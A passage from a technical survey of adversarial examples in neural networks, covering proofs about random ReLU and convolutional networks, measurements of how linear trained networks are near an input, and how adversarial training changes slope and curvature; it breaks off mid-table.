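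Bubeck and colleagues tested networks of ordinary size. They drew 100 random ReLU networks for each architecture and tried 100 random inputs on each. With one hidden layer, more than 50 input coordinates and more than 50 hidden units, one gradient step of suitable length always flipped the sign of the output. The same was true of networks with up to six hidden layers, although the deeper ones had to be larger. The search allowed steps of length up to about 14, which is a substantial change to an input with 50 coordinates. But the average step needed stayed about the same as the number of coordinates grew, as the theory predicts, so it shrank relative to the input. The conclusion seems to hold at sizes far below those the proofs cover.

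### Linearity in one direction is enough

The sufficient condition concerns only the line along which the attacker moves. Bubeck, Bartlett and their colleagues proved the stronger result that the gradient is nearly constant in every direction around x. Their limits on width come from having to control all those directions at once.

Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, proved only that the output is nearly linear along the gradient at x. Proving this weaker property let them drop the limits on width. Their theorem covers networks with any fixed number of layers, as long as the widths grow with the number of inputs, however slowly or quickly. The activation function may have kinks, as long as its slope is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial.

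Restricting attention to one line creates a new difficulty. The gradient depends on the weights, so once you know the gradient, you can no longer treat the weights as random. Montanari and Wu got around this by working out how little information the gradient gives about the weights. In a network with one hidden layer, the slopes of the units depend on the first-layer weights only through the numbers w·x. Those numbers give no information about how the weights act on directions perpendicular to x, so that part of the weights can be treated as a fresh random draw.

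They could then write down how a gradient step changes each hidden unit's input. The step shrinks that input very slightly, adds random noise of size about 1/√d, and adds a shift of size about 1/√k whose sign depends on the unit's output weight. When the layer is wider than the network's input, the noise on a typical unit is larger than the shift. But the noise cancels across the layer, while the shifts all push the output the same way and add up to a fixed amount. This is the previous section's cancellation argument about pixels, applied to hidden units.

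The fixed amount matches the linear prediction and gives the constants that "of order 1/√d" leaves out. For a very large random ReLU network with one hidden layer, the limiting formula implies that a gradient step of length r flips the output's sign with the probability that a standard normal variable falls between −r and r.

| Length of step | Share of input length, d = 150,528 | Signs flipped |
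|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 68% |
| 2 | 0.52% | 95% |
| 3 | 0.77% | 99.7% |

Extremely wide random networks behave like Gaussian processes, a standard model of random functions. Earlier theorems limited the network's width, so they left open whether exponential width makes a network safer. Montanari and Wu removed those limits and showed that networks this wide are no safer.

A more elaborate attack could not do much better than this single step. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, estimated the steepest slope that such a network has anywhere. For wide enough networks with L hidden layers and no bias terms, the ratio of this slope to the slope at a fixed input is at most a constant times √(ln(eL)). The square root is about 1.8 for ten layers. To bring the output to zero, an attack must move the input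 by at least the output's size divided by the steepest slope, so searching the whole neighbourhood would shorten the perturbation only modestly. Their estimates give the same conclusion for the L∞ norm.

### Very deep random networks

All these theorems fix the number of layers, and some limit on depth is necessary. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random ReLU network with d inputs and at least d³ layers, each of a suitable and much larger width, is nearly constant on inputs of equal length. With probability at least 0.9, the relative difference between its outputs at any two such inputs is at most a constant multiple of √(log d / d). For large d, the network then gives every input the same label, so it has no adversarial examples.

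The reason is that each random ReLU layer pulls different inputs closer together in direction. If two signals enter a wide layer at an angle θ, the cosine of the angle between them when they leave is about

sin θ / π + (1 − θ/π) cos θ.

Two opposite inputs have a cosine of −1. After the first layer the cosine is 0, and after the second, third and fourth it is 0.32, 0.49 and 0.60. It keeps rising towards 1, until the final layer receives almost the same signal for every input.

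For MNIST digits, d³ is 482 million layers, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to networks that people use. Bartlett and colleagues also don't know how vulnerability declines between a fixed depth and d³. The example is still instructive because, according to estimates by Dirksen and colleagues, the gradient at a fixed input stays as steep relative to the output as in a shallow network. The linear approximation would still predict that the output changes sign at a relative distance of about 1/√d, but the output stays far from zero. The function has become rough, with steep slopes that last for only tiny distances. The linearity premise therefore fails even though the slope premise holds, as in the quadratic example at the start.

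Montanari and Wu point out that this network is special because it gives every input the same label. If someone rebalanced a very deep random network so that both labels were common, adversarial examples would have to reappear. Montanari and Wu suspect, though, that these would be hard to find with a single gradient step because the function is so rough.

### Proofs from geometry

The argument that adversarial examples would reappear comes from isoperimetry, the study of how small a boundary can be for the volume it encloses. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d, and that a classifier gives each of two labels to half of them. The boundary that stays furthest from the inputs overall is a flat cut through the centre. When d is large, even this cut is close to almost every input, with 99.7% of the sphere lying within a distance of 3. Any other even split has at least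 as much of the sphere within that distance of its boundary.

That is the same distance as in the last row of the table, but the proof doesn't involve gradients and applies to a classifier with any boundary, however jagged. It therefore explains why adversarial examples are common but not why an attacker can find one in a single step, as Montanari and Wu stress. An attacker who knew only that an error lay within a distance of 3 would still have to search a ball in 150,528 dimensions, where random guesses almost always fail.

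The argument also assumes that inputs fill the sphere, but photographs do not. Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about all classifiers likewise depends on how spread out the data are. In a random network, the randomness of the weights can make up for the lack of spread in the data. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first-layer weights the opposite way, and rotating random weights does not change their distribution. A fixed photograph in a random network therefore behaves like a random point on the sphere.

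*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) uses this symmetry for convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. The theorem covers random ReLU networks of any fixed depth, with no upper limit on width. If the activation function instead satisfies ψ(−u) = −ψ(u), as the hyperbolic tangent does, negating the network's input negates its output. This guarantees an even split between the labels, so only the first layer has to be random. There can be any number of later layers, with any weights.

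Daniely's proof does not give a method for finding the adversarial example. The distance in the theorem is also too long for some inputs, because it depends partly on the number of values at each position rather than the total number. A colour photograph has only three values per position, so the theorem is not useful for networks that read raw pixels.

Within a year, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) fixed much of this with a gradient argument in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They proved that one gradient step flips the sign of a random convolutional network's output with probability at least 0.95, at a relative distance of order one over the square root of the total number of inputs. Up to a constant, no attack on a random linear function can do better. The proof requires a fixed depth, a smooth activation function and a number of channels that doesn't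 increase much from layer to layer. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, although they conjecture that the result extends to it.

Their proof sketch amounts to checking the sufficient condition from the previous section. With high probability, the output is at most some constant a, the gradient's length is at least C, and the gradient changes by no more than C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. The output therefore reaches zero within a distance of 1.5a/C.

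### What training does to a small network

These proofs apply only to untrained networks. Training makes the weights depend on the inputs, so the cosine between gradient and input can grow, and the proofs don't show that the gradient stays steady after training. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved the best-known theorem on trained networks in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*. They considered ReLU networks with one hidden layer and two classes, and idealised training as gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They used the logistic or exponential loss, neither of which ever reaches zero, so the weights keep growing even after the network classifies every training example correctly.

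Earlier theorems by other researchers describe where the weights are heading. Apart from their overall scale, they approach a solution to a particular problem, which is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Researchers call this margin maximisation, since it amounts to getting the largest margin from weights of a given size. (Strictly, the weights approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution, which may not be the best one.)

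Maximising the margin helps make a linear classifier robust, because small weights with a margin of 1 keep the boundary far from the training points. Vardi and colleagues showed that adding a hidden layer can reverse this, and gave an example simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a training set has d examples, each with a single non-zero coordinate, equal to √d, in a different position. Half the examples belong to the positive class and half to the negative class. Two networks each have one hidden unit per example, and each unit adds to the output or subtracts from it according to its example's class.

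- In the robust network, unit j computes max{0, 2xⱼ·x/d − 1}, where xⱼ is its example. It outputs 1 on that example, and every other example is a distance of √d/2 from switching it on.
- In the fragile network, unit j computes max{0, xⱼ·x/d}. It also outputs 1 on its own example, but every other example lies exactly on its kink.

Both networks give every training example a margin of 1. The fragile network does so with smaller weights and no bias terms, so it is better by the standard of margin maximisation. Adding 4/d times the sum of all the negative examples to a positive example fools this network. Each of the d/2 negative units switches on and subtracts 4/d, so together they subtract 2 and the output falls from 1 to −1. The change has length 2√2, or about 2.8, for any d. With 150,528 inputs, no change shorter than 194 can fool the robust network on a training example.

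The general theorem covers training examples of length √d that are nearly at right angles to one another, with a fair share in each class. With m examples, a single vector of length at most of order √(d/m) makes the network misclassify every one of them when it is added to examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other. This holds for any width and any starting weights, as long as training drives the loss to zero. Yet some network also fits the same data and keeps its classifications under any change of length up to a fixed fraction of √d.

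That vector is proportional to the difference between the sum of the positive examples and the sum of the negative ones, so it depends only on the training data. The same change therefore fools every network of this kind that training could produce. This proves that adversarial examples transfer between these networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had explained transfer by supposing that different networks learn similar weights.

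It is less clear whether the theorem supports the linear explanation. In the fragile network, the output falls in a straight line along the attack, and the damage comes from many tiny effects that add up. But the gradient doesn't exist at the training example, because a step in the opposite direction leaves the output unchanged. If software sets the slope of ReLU at zero to zero, it computes a gradient of length 1/√d, which implies a distance of √d to the boundary. The real distance is at most 2.8, so the linear approximation at that input would miss the attack.

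The conditions are also narrow. For random inputs with 150,528 coordinates, the theorem allows only a few dozen training examples, and it applies only to those examples, not to new ones. Vardi and colleagues therefore trained networks on larger sets, using inputs with up to d = 1,000 coordinates and as many as d^1.5 examples, or about 31,600 when d = 1,000. A single short vector still flipped the label of every example whose margin was within 10% of the smallest, a group that included at least 92% of examples. Changing the network width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the inputs were random points with labels chosen by coin flip, so the networks could only memorise them.

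### Later results on training

Margin maximisation doesn't always lead to a fragile network. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, describe a theorem by Min and Vidal in which gradient flow reaches robust solutions when the data is clustered and the activation is a modified ReLU raised to a power. They also cite work by Frei, Melamed and their colleagues on further settings where gradient flow doesn't reach robust solutions. Robustness seems to depend on the data and the activation function, and nobody has a general rule for predicting it in realistic problems.

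Smorodinsky and colleagues add that even when training eventually makes a network more robust, it may take impossibly long to do so. They analysed a tiny network with two ReLU units and one input, trained on two examples at −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0. But for almost every choice of starting weights, the boundary's distance from 0 shrinks only as 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, and then to a trillion to halve it again. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, which is plausible but unproved.

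Another approach is to study training that barely moves the weights. Very wide networks can learn this way, and the neural tangent kernel describes them by a model that is linear in the weights, though not in the input. Since the weights stay close to their random starting values, the theorems about random networks might carry over. Dirksen and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Evangelidis and Krahmer that extends upper bounds on the slope to networks trained this way, for smooth activation functions. An upper bound limits how vulnerable a network can be, but it can't show that adversarial examples exist. Dirksen and colleagues also list one 2023 paper that proves vulnerability in kernel models under certain assumptions. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) describes the robustness of these models after ordinary training as largely unexplored, particularly when they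 overfit.

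## Measuring how linear trained networks are near an input

Nobody has proved how a realistic trained network behaves between an image and its nearest adversarial example, so researchers have to measure it. The most direct test measures the margin's linearity error at the adversarial example. Most studies report other quantities, such as the number of kinks between the two inputs, the change in the gradient, or the gap between two attacks. None of these determines the linearity error, so each result needs interpretation.

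### Finding every kink on a line

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced ExactLine, an algorithm that finds every kink a piecewise linear network has on the straight line between two inputs. An affine layer turns a straight line into another straight line, so the number entering each unit of the first ReLU layer changes at a constant rate along the line and crosses zero at most once. ExactLine can therefore compute the crossing from the values at the two ends. If they are q and r, with opposite signs, the crossing lies a fraction q/(q − r) of the way from the first end to the second.

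For example, in the two-unit network from the first section, an FGSM step of 0.35 that lowers the margin moves the input from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.55). The first unit's input falls from 0.4 to −0.3, so that unit switches off 0.4/0.7, or 57%, of the way along the step. The second unit's input stays at −0.2, so the margin has only one kink along the step. The margin falls from 0.9 to 0.5 at the kink and then stays constant. The local linear approximation predicts a margin of 0.2 at the end of the step, so the linearity error is 0.3.

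In a deeper network, the line reaches the second ReLU layer with a bend wherever a first-layer unit switched. ExactLine cuts the line at those bends, repeats the calculation on each straight piece, and does the same for each later layer. With L layers of d units, the number of pieces could grow as d to the power L. In practice, most units stay on or stay off along the whole line, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could analyse networks with more than 60,000 units in seconds. Large ImageNet networks took over an hour because their max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, are slow to analyse.

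### What lies between an image and its FGSM example

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran ExactLine on lines from test images to FGSM examples that the network misclassified. They divided the number of linear pieces on each line by its length to get a density, then compared this with the density on a line from the same image to a copy with a random change of the same size. For networks trained in the usual way, the ratios of the two densities were as follows.

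| Data | Median ratio, FGSM to random | Middle half of lines |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.78 | 1.60 to 2.02 |

For one CIFAR-10 image of a bird that the network classified as a cat after an FGSM perturbation, the density was 213 towards the adversarial example and 129 towards the random one. On MNIST, the FGSM line was less dense than the random one about a quarter of the time.

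The linear explanation requires that the gradient change little between an image and its adversarial example, not that the two lie in the same linear region. In the random network of the previous section, about 80 units in a layer switch before the attacker reaches the boundary, yet the gradient changes by only 4%. Sotoudeh and Thakur took a shared linear region to be the explanation's fundamental assumption and concluded that they had falsified the explanation. Their measurements do refute that assumption, but a count of the region boundaries crossed doesn't measure how much the gradient changes at each one.

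The higher density of kinks along FGSM lines is also weaker evidence of nonlinearity than it looks. An attack that changes the output a lot probably moves the hidden units further than noise does, so more of them cross zero. In the linear example with weights of ±1/√d, a deliberate change to a CIFAR-10 image shifts the score 55 times as far as random noise of the same size per pixel. If real networks behave similarly, an FGSM line, despite having 1.8 times as many kinks as a noise line, has far fewer per unit of change in the output.

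Another experiment in the same paper suggests that crossing a kink usually changes the gradient little. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from an all-black image to CIFAR-10 test images and calculated a weighted average of the gradient along each line. On three convolutional networks, the lines crossed an average of 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 linear regions. About 92, 92 and 223 evenly spaced samples were enough to get within 5% of the exact average, excluding images that needed more than 1,000 samples. Either the gradient varies only moderately between regions, or it drifts slowly across many of them. These lines are much longer than an adversarial perturbation, so the results give only a rough idea of how the gradient behaves close to an image.

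### Does a changed gradient spoil the prediction?

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the linear explanation doesn't require a single shared linear region, and that a reasonably constant gradient would be enough. So they compared the gradient at each image with the gradient in every piece of the line, giving longer pieces more weight. The average error was above 250%. They took this as further evidence against the linear explanation, because the linear approximation at the image seemed to describe the network poorly along the line.

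How damaging this is depends on how they calculated the percentage, and they give no formula. Suppose they divided the length of the difference between the two gradients by the length of the starting gradient. An error of 250% then means that the later gradient is at least 1.5 times as long as the first, so the near-constant gradient that Bubeck and colleagues proved for random networks would clearly not hold after training. If they instead averaged a percentage for each coordinate, a few coordinates with tiny starting slopes could dominate the result, because a slope that goes from 0.001 to 0.05 counts as a change of 4,900%.

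Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the starting gradient as the one FGSM uses, which is normally the gradient of the loss. The loss gradient grows as the network becomes less confident, even if the margin is exactly linear. With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss, it is the margin's gradient multiplied by −1/(1 + e^M), where M is the margin. As M falls from 3 to 0, the size of that multiplier rises from 0.047 to 0.5, an increase of more than 900%. ExactLine works on piecewise linear outputs, though, so they may well have used the gradients of the scores, which don't have this problem.

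Even if the percentage refers to the length of the score gradient, most of the change may not affect the linear prediction. The change in margin along a path depends only on the gradient's component in the direction of the path. Suppose the gradient starts as (1, 0) and becomes (1, 2.5) while the attacker moves along the first axis. The gradient has changed by 250%, but the linear prediction is still exact.

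This can easily happen in high dimensions, where a random vector is almost at right angles to any chosen path. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so adding to the gradient a random vector 2.5 times as long would typically change the slope along the path by 2.5/√3,072, or 4.5%, of the gradient's original length. But the changes in a trained network need not be random, and they could be concentrated along the attack.

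ExactLine could show whether the slope along the attack stays steady enough for the linear argument to work. It computes the exact output at every kink, so comparing the true margin with the linear prediction would take almost no extra work. Sotoudeh and Thakur point out in an appendix that their definition of a piece requires only a constant directional derivative along the line, which is weaker than a constant gradient. But their adversarial experiment compares whole gradients, and they don't report the linearity error. Their results rule out a single shared region and probably rule out a nearly constant gradient, but the slope along the attack could still be steady enough. All of their FGSM lines ended in a misclassification, so the margin fell below zero on every one.

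### One step against many

Comparing attacks gives some indirect evidence about that slope. DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2016, treats the network as linear around the current input and steps to the nearest boundary that this approximation predicts. It then recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. If the margins were exactly linear, the first step would land on the boundary.

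If the margin is 1 − t + 0.1t², the first step goes to t = 1, where the margin is still 0.1. The second goes to t = 1.125, very close to where the margin reaches zero. The margin left after the first step measures the linearity error, so an attack that needs only a few steps suggests that the slope changes only moderately.

However, DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it can't detect a margin that falls faster than predicted. With the earlier margin 1 − t − 50t², the first step also goes to t = 1, and the attack stops there because the label has changed, even though the boundary is at about t = 0.13. The number of steps therefore reveals only the linearity errors that hinder the attacker.

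FGSM and PGD use only the signs of the gradient's coordinates. Zhao and Bagchi (2025), in *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, compared FGSM with a seven-step PGD attack on a Swin transformer, a type of image model that uses attention. Each PGD step moved every coordinate by a quarter of the maximum allowed change. If PGD starts from the original image, a coordinate whose gradient never changes sign reaches that maximum after four steps and stays there, which is where FGSM puts it. The two perturbations can then differ only in coordinates whose gradient changes sign along the way.

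Zhao and Bagchi measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations on photographs from the Caltech256 dataset and found that they diverged as the budget grew. The cosine is a crude measure of nonlinearity. If 10% of the coordinates end at opposite limits, it falls to 0.8, whether those coordinates have negligible slopes or account for most of the attack's effect. It also doesn't change if the gradient triples in length but keeps its signs.

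Zhao and Bagchi found a similar pattern when they used the attacks for training. When they retrained only the last layer, using FGSM instead of PGD lowered robustness by 0.1 percentage points at a budget of 4/255, 1.1 points at 8/255 and 5.9 points at 32/255. They attribute the difference at large budgets to FGSM being a weaker attack. So at the budgets people normally use, a single gradient seems to be a good guide on this model. But they started from a network that others had already trained on adversarial examples, which tends to make networks more linear, so an ordinary transformer may behave differently.

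*SmoothShift* (2026) tested an adaptive version of PGD on current vision-language models, which take both images and text. The tasks were captioning images and answering questions about text in images. The attack became stronger with more iterations, and also when smaller steps were allowed. Like the gap between FGSM and PGD on older networks, this implies some nonlinearity, but it doesn't measure how much of the damage the first step had already done.

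### Gradient directions along an attack

One can also measure how much the gradient turns during PGD. Durgule (2026) did this in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, using a network with two convolutional layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For 3,000 correctly classified images per model, Durgule started PGD at a random point within a budget of 0.1, moved each pixel by 0.025 per step, and computed the cosine between the gradients at successive steps. The cosine is 1 if the direction doesn't change and 0 if the gradients are at right angles.

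Durgule compared an ordinary model with two trained on adversarial examples. The table lists the cosine at the first step for the two adversarially trained models, followed by their accuracy under a stronger version of PGD with three restarts.

| Budget used in training | Cosine at first step | Accuracy, budget 0.1 | Accuracy, budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.758 | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 0.198 | 75.3% | 68.2% |

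The more robust model had the less stable gradient. The ordinary model started with moderate alignment, which declined during the attack, and it misclassified every test image at both budgets. It was therefore the most vulnerable of the three models but ranked in the middle by alignment. This is expected if linearity and steepness are separate properties.

Many of the ordinary model's errors appeared after the first PGD update. The gradient at a random point near the image was apparently enough to find an adversarial example, although the random starting noise may already have changed some predicted labels.

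The cosine of 0.198 comes from one small architecture and one dataset, so it is not a general figure for trained networks. It also varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 0.300. A cosine does not measure the gradient's length. Durgule suggests that training with the larger budget may have flattened the loss around each image, in which case the first gradients would be short and their directions would matter little.

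### Depth and distance

Deeper networks may have less stable gradients. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi et al., 2017) studied networks at the start of training and found that the correlation between gradients at different inputs falls exponentially with depth in plain feedforward networks. In very deep ones, the gradients look like white noise. The correlation falls much more slowly in networks with skip connections, which let a signal bypass some of the layers and are used in most modern image models and transformers.

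The distance between the inputs matters as much as the depth. In a wide random ReLU layer, if two signals are at an angle θ, a fraction θ/π of the units are active for one signal and inactive for the other. Each layer multiplies the cosine between the two gradients by about 1 − θ/π. The first layer halves this cosine for two unrelated images at right angles. But an adversarial example for a photograph with 150,528 coordinates may differ from the original by an angle of only 0.0026, as in the random networks of the previous section. The factor is then 0.9992 per layer, and the cosine is still 0.96 after 50 layers.

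Gradients can therefore be unrelated from one photograph to the next and still be almost constant over the distance an attacker needs. The calculation covers only random weights, and training may well make the gradient change direction faster. Still, the decorrelation that Balduzzi and colleagues found is not by itself evidence against the linear explanation.

### Curvature without second derivatives

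The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is usually used to describe how fast a smooth function's gradient changes, but it can't do this for the scores of a ReLU network. The gradient is constant inside each linear region, so the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. The gradient changes only at the boundaries between regions, where the second derivatives don't exist. In the two-unit network, the Hessian is zero on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, yet the gradient jumps from (1, −1) to (0, 0) when the first unit switches off.

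One solution is to divide the difference between the gradients at two nearby points by the distance between the points, but the result depends on that distance. The gradient jump in the example has length 1.4, so two points on opposite sides of the kink give a curvature of 14 if they are 0.1 apart and 140 if they are 0.01 apart. Two points on the same side give zero. A curvature figure for a ReLU network therefore means little without the distance used to measure it.

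Another solution is to round off the kinks in ReLU. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) used the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βu))/β, whose second derivative is never more than β/4. A larger β makes softplus closer to ReLU but allows sharper bends. They also extended their theory to ReLU by treating each kink as an infinitely narrow spike in the second derivative, with an area equal to the jump in slope.

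One study examined gradients as explanations, since people often use them to show which pixels influenced a decision. It added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation between 0.5% and 2.5% of the pixel range. Accuracy fell only mildly and the labels mostly stayed the same, but the gradient maps became much less similar to the originals. The noise is large compared with typical adversarial perturbations, though. Its L2 norm is about 0.28 at the lowest level and 1.4 at the highest, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

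Paiton and colleagues found the boundary closer than that for nearly every image they tested. For each of the 50 perpendicular directions described earlier, they minimised a combination of the perturbation's length and the inverse of the loss. Their accuracy figures for a normally trained CIFAR-10 network imply the following counts for 100 correctly classified test images.

| Direction | Boundary within 0.1 | Within 0.25 | Within 0.5 |
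|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 46 | 98 | 100 |
| 2nd | 34 | 95 | 100 |
| 5th | 17 | 92 | 100 |
| 10th | 12 | 89 | 100 |

An attacker limited to the tenth direction would still fool the network on 89 of the 100 images with a change of length 0.25. These distances are upper bounds, since a better search might find shorter perturbations.

To measure distances between these directions, Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions in each subspace, which contains all combinations of the first few perturbations. They counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before any pixel left its allowed range. For the normally trained network, as few as 40% of the directions in some subspaces met this condition. Longer distances are more likely to exceed the pixel limits, so the reported averages are probably somewhat too low.

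They also measured the curvature of the boundary itself, for 50 images and 10 directions per image. For this, they trained networks with the exponential linear unit (ELU), which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a smooth curve. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. In normally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be away from the image. The boundary was more curved within the adversarial subspaces than within random ones, and more curved near adversarial examples than between pairs of ordinary test images. Training method affected these results much more than architecture did.

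The directions that matter most to an attacker are therefore among the less flat ones, which fits the finding that FGSM lines cross more kinks than random lines. But a boundary's curvature doesn't determine the margin's linearity error. For example, the margin (1 − t)³ has a flat boundary, the plane t = 1, but its slope at t = 0 is −3, so the linear approximation there puts the boundary at t = 1/3. Conversely, a boundary can be curved without misleading an attacker who heads for its nearest point.

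The numerical methods are also still in dispute. Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for boundary curvature are wrong because they fail on a sphere, where every curvature should equal one divided by the radius. The error in the formula they attribute to Poole and colleagues (2016) is less serious than it sounds. That formula returns one extra value, a zero for the direction at right angles to the boundary, and including this zero in the average accounts for the whole error in their test. Paiton and colleagues' own printed formula has a mismatched index in one of its mixed second derivatives. Testing on a sphere cannot reveal this mistake, because a sphere's mixed derivatives are all zero. If their code contains the same mistake, some of the curvature values could be wrong, but it would not affect the boundary distances.

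### Larger and more recent models

Most of these measurements come from small convolutional networks. *Semantic Router* (2025) is one of the few papers to report a linearity error for large vision-language models. It is mainly about a single perturbation that makes a model give different wrong answers to different images. Its theory assumes local linearity, so its appendix tests that assumption on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

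The test starts with the perturbation alone and adds a natural image in increasing amounts α. At each step, it compares the model's image features with those predicted by a linear approximation at the perturbation. The table gives the length of the error divided by the length of the true feature vector.

| Step α | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
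| 1 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

The description suggests that α is the L2 length of the step in pixel units. If so, an attack that changes every value in a 300 × 300 colour image by 4/255 to 8/255 corresponds to an α of about 8 to 16. At α = 10, the linear approximation is fairly good for InternVL3 but poor for the other two models, even though all three are similar in size.

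The paper concludes that all three models are clearly linear for small enough steps. The numbers support that for InternVL3, but less so for Qwen2.5-VL. For a differentiable function, the error must shrink faster than the step once the step is small enough. But cutting the step size α tenfold, from 1 to 0.1, reduces the error only from 0.49 to 0.21 for Qwen2.5-VL and from 0.20 to 0.05 for LLaVA-1.5. Unless rounding errors explain this pattern, neither model has reached the range where the linear approximation becomes reliable.

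A low error doesn't prove linearity either, because the error is measured relative to the size of the whole feature vector. If the step barely changes the features, even a prediction of no change would give a low error. Dividing the error by the actual change in the features would be a better test.

The path also differs from an attack because it starts from a perturbation rather than a natural image, and heads towards an ordinary picture rather than along a gradient. The features are many numbers, but an attacker needs to predict only one, the margin or the loss. As with Sotoudeh and Thakur's gradients, large errors in the features could have almost no effect on that number.

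*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that input gradients vary more in a vision transformer than in two convolutional networks, with values of 0.345 against 0.247 and 0.268 on CIFAR-10. These values describe how the average length of the loss gradient varies between batches of images, so they don't show how linear each network is near an input. Even a model with exactly linear class scores would show such variation, because its loss gradient depends on how confident it is about each image. The basic measurement, the predicted and actual margins at the end of a successful attack on a natural image, is still missing for large current models.

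## Training networks to be more linear or less

Training networks to resist attacks makes them more linear, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were vulnerable because they are too linear. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained an 18-layer image network for 20 extra epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial versions of CIFAR-10 images. They then estimated the curvature of the loss around 100 test images by comparing gradients a short distance apart, and found that it had fallen sharply. Paiton and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples also flattens the decision boundaries and moves them further from the images.

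Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that linearity near the input improves robustness, contrary to the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues. Both groups can be right, because "too linear" conflates how steep a function is with how much it bends.

### Separating slope from curvature

Suppose the margin starts at 1 and, at distance t along the attacker's path, equals

margin = 1 − st − ½kt².

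Here s is the slope at the input and k is the curvature. Under the linear approximation, the margin reaches zero at a distance of 1/s. If k is positive, the margin falls faster and faster and reaches zero sooner, at a distance of (√(s² + 2k) − s)/k.

| Slope s | Curvature k | Predicted distance to an error | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
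| 0.1 | 4 | 10 | 0.68 |

The network with s = 1 and k = 4 can stand for an ordinary one. Removing its curvature doubles the distance to an error, and making it ten times less steep increases the distance by about a third. Doing both multiplies the distance by 20. A robust network can therefore be more linear than an ordinary one, as long as it is also much less steep. The fragile linear models that Goodfellow and colleagues described are steep.

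They were also hoping for a different kind of bend, in which the function levels off, as RBF networks do. This corresponds to a negative k. With s = 1 and k = −1, the margin never falls below 0.5. But the attacker chooses the path, and a function of thousands of inputs can level off along one path and fall faster along another.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proved a version of this for many dimensions, treating the loss as a quadratic function near the input. Let c be the rise in loss that causes an error, ‖g‖ the length of the loss gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction, assumed positive. No perturbation with an L2 norm below

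(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖)/ν

can cause an error. This is the formula from the example, and it shrinks when either the slope or the curvature grows. They also proved an upper bound on the shortest successful perturbation, which replaces ‖g‖ with the gradient's component along the most curved direction. The two bounds coincide if the gradient points exactly that way. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 before the extra training and 0.90 after it, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. So the loss bends most in roughly the direction that a gradient attack takes.

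### Training on the worst case

Adversarial training replaces the ordinary loss on each training image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget. It looks for weights θ that minimise

the sum over training examples (x, y) of the maximum, over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of loss(x + δ, y; θ).

Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network, so training alternates between two approximate steps. First, an attack such as PGD holds the weights fixed and searches for a δ that raises the loss on each image in a batch. Then the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Every step of the attack needs another gradient computation, so a ten-step attack makes training roughly ten times slower.

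In the example above, with a budget of 1 and a positive k, the worst margin is 1 − s − ½k. Lowering either s or k raises it. Adversarial training can therefore reduce curvature even though its objective has no explicit curvature term.

Further training by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues made their network much more robust. With a budget of 4/255, its accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under 20-step PGD. They attribute the smaller gap between the attacks to the lower curvature, which makes a single gradient a better guide. Part of the change may reflect a flatter function, on which neither attack has much effect.

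The attack used in training has to be strong enough. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps and a budget of 8/255. They measured the largest linearity error within the budget:

γ(ε, x) = the maximum, over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|,

where ℓ is the loss.

| PGD steps in training | Size of γ | Accuracy under a strong attack |
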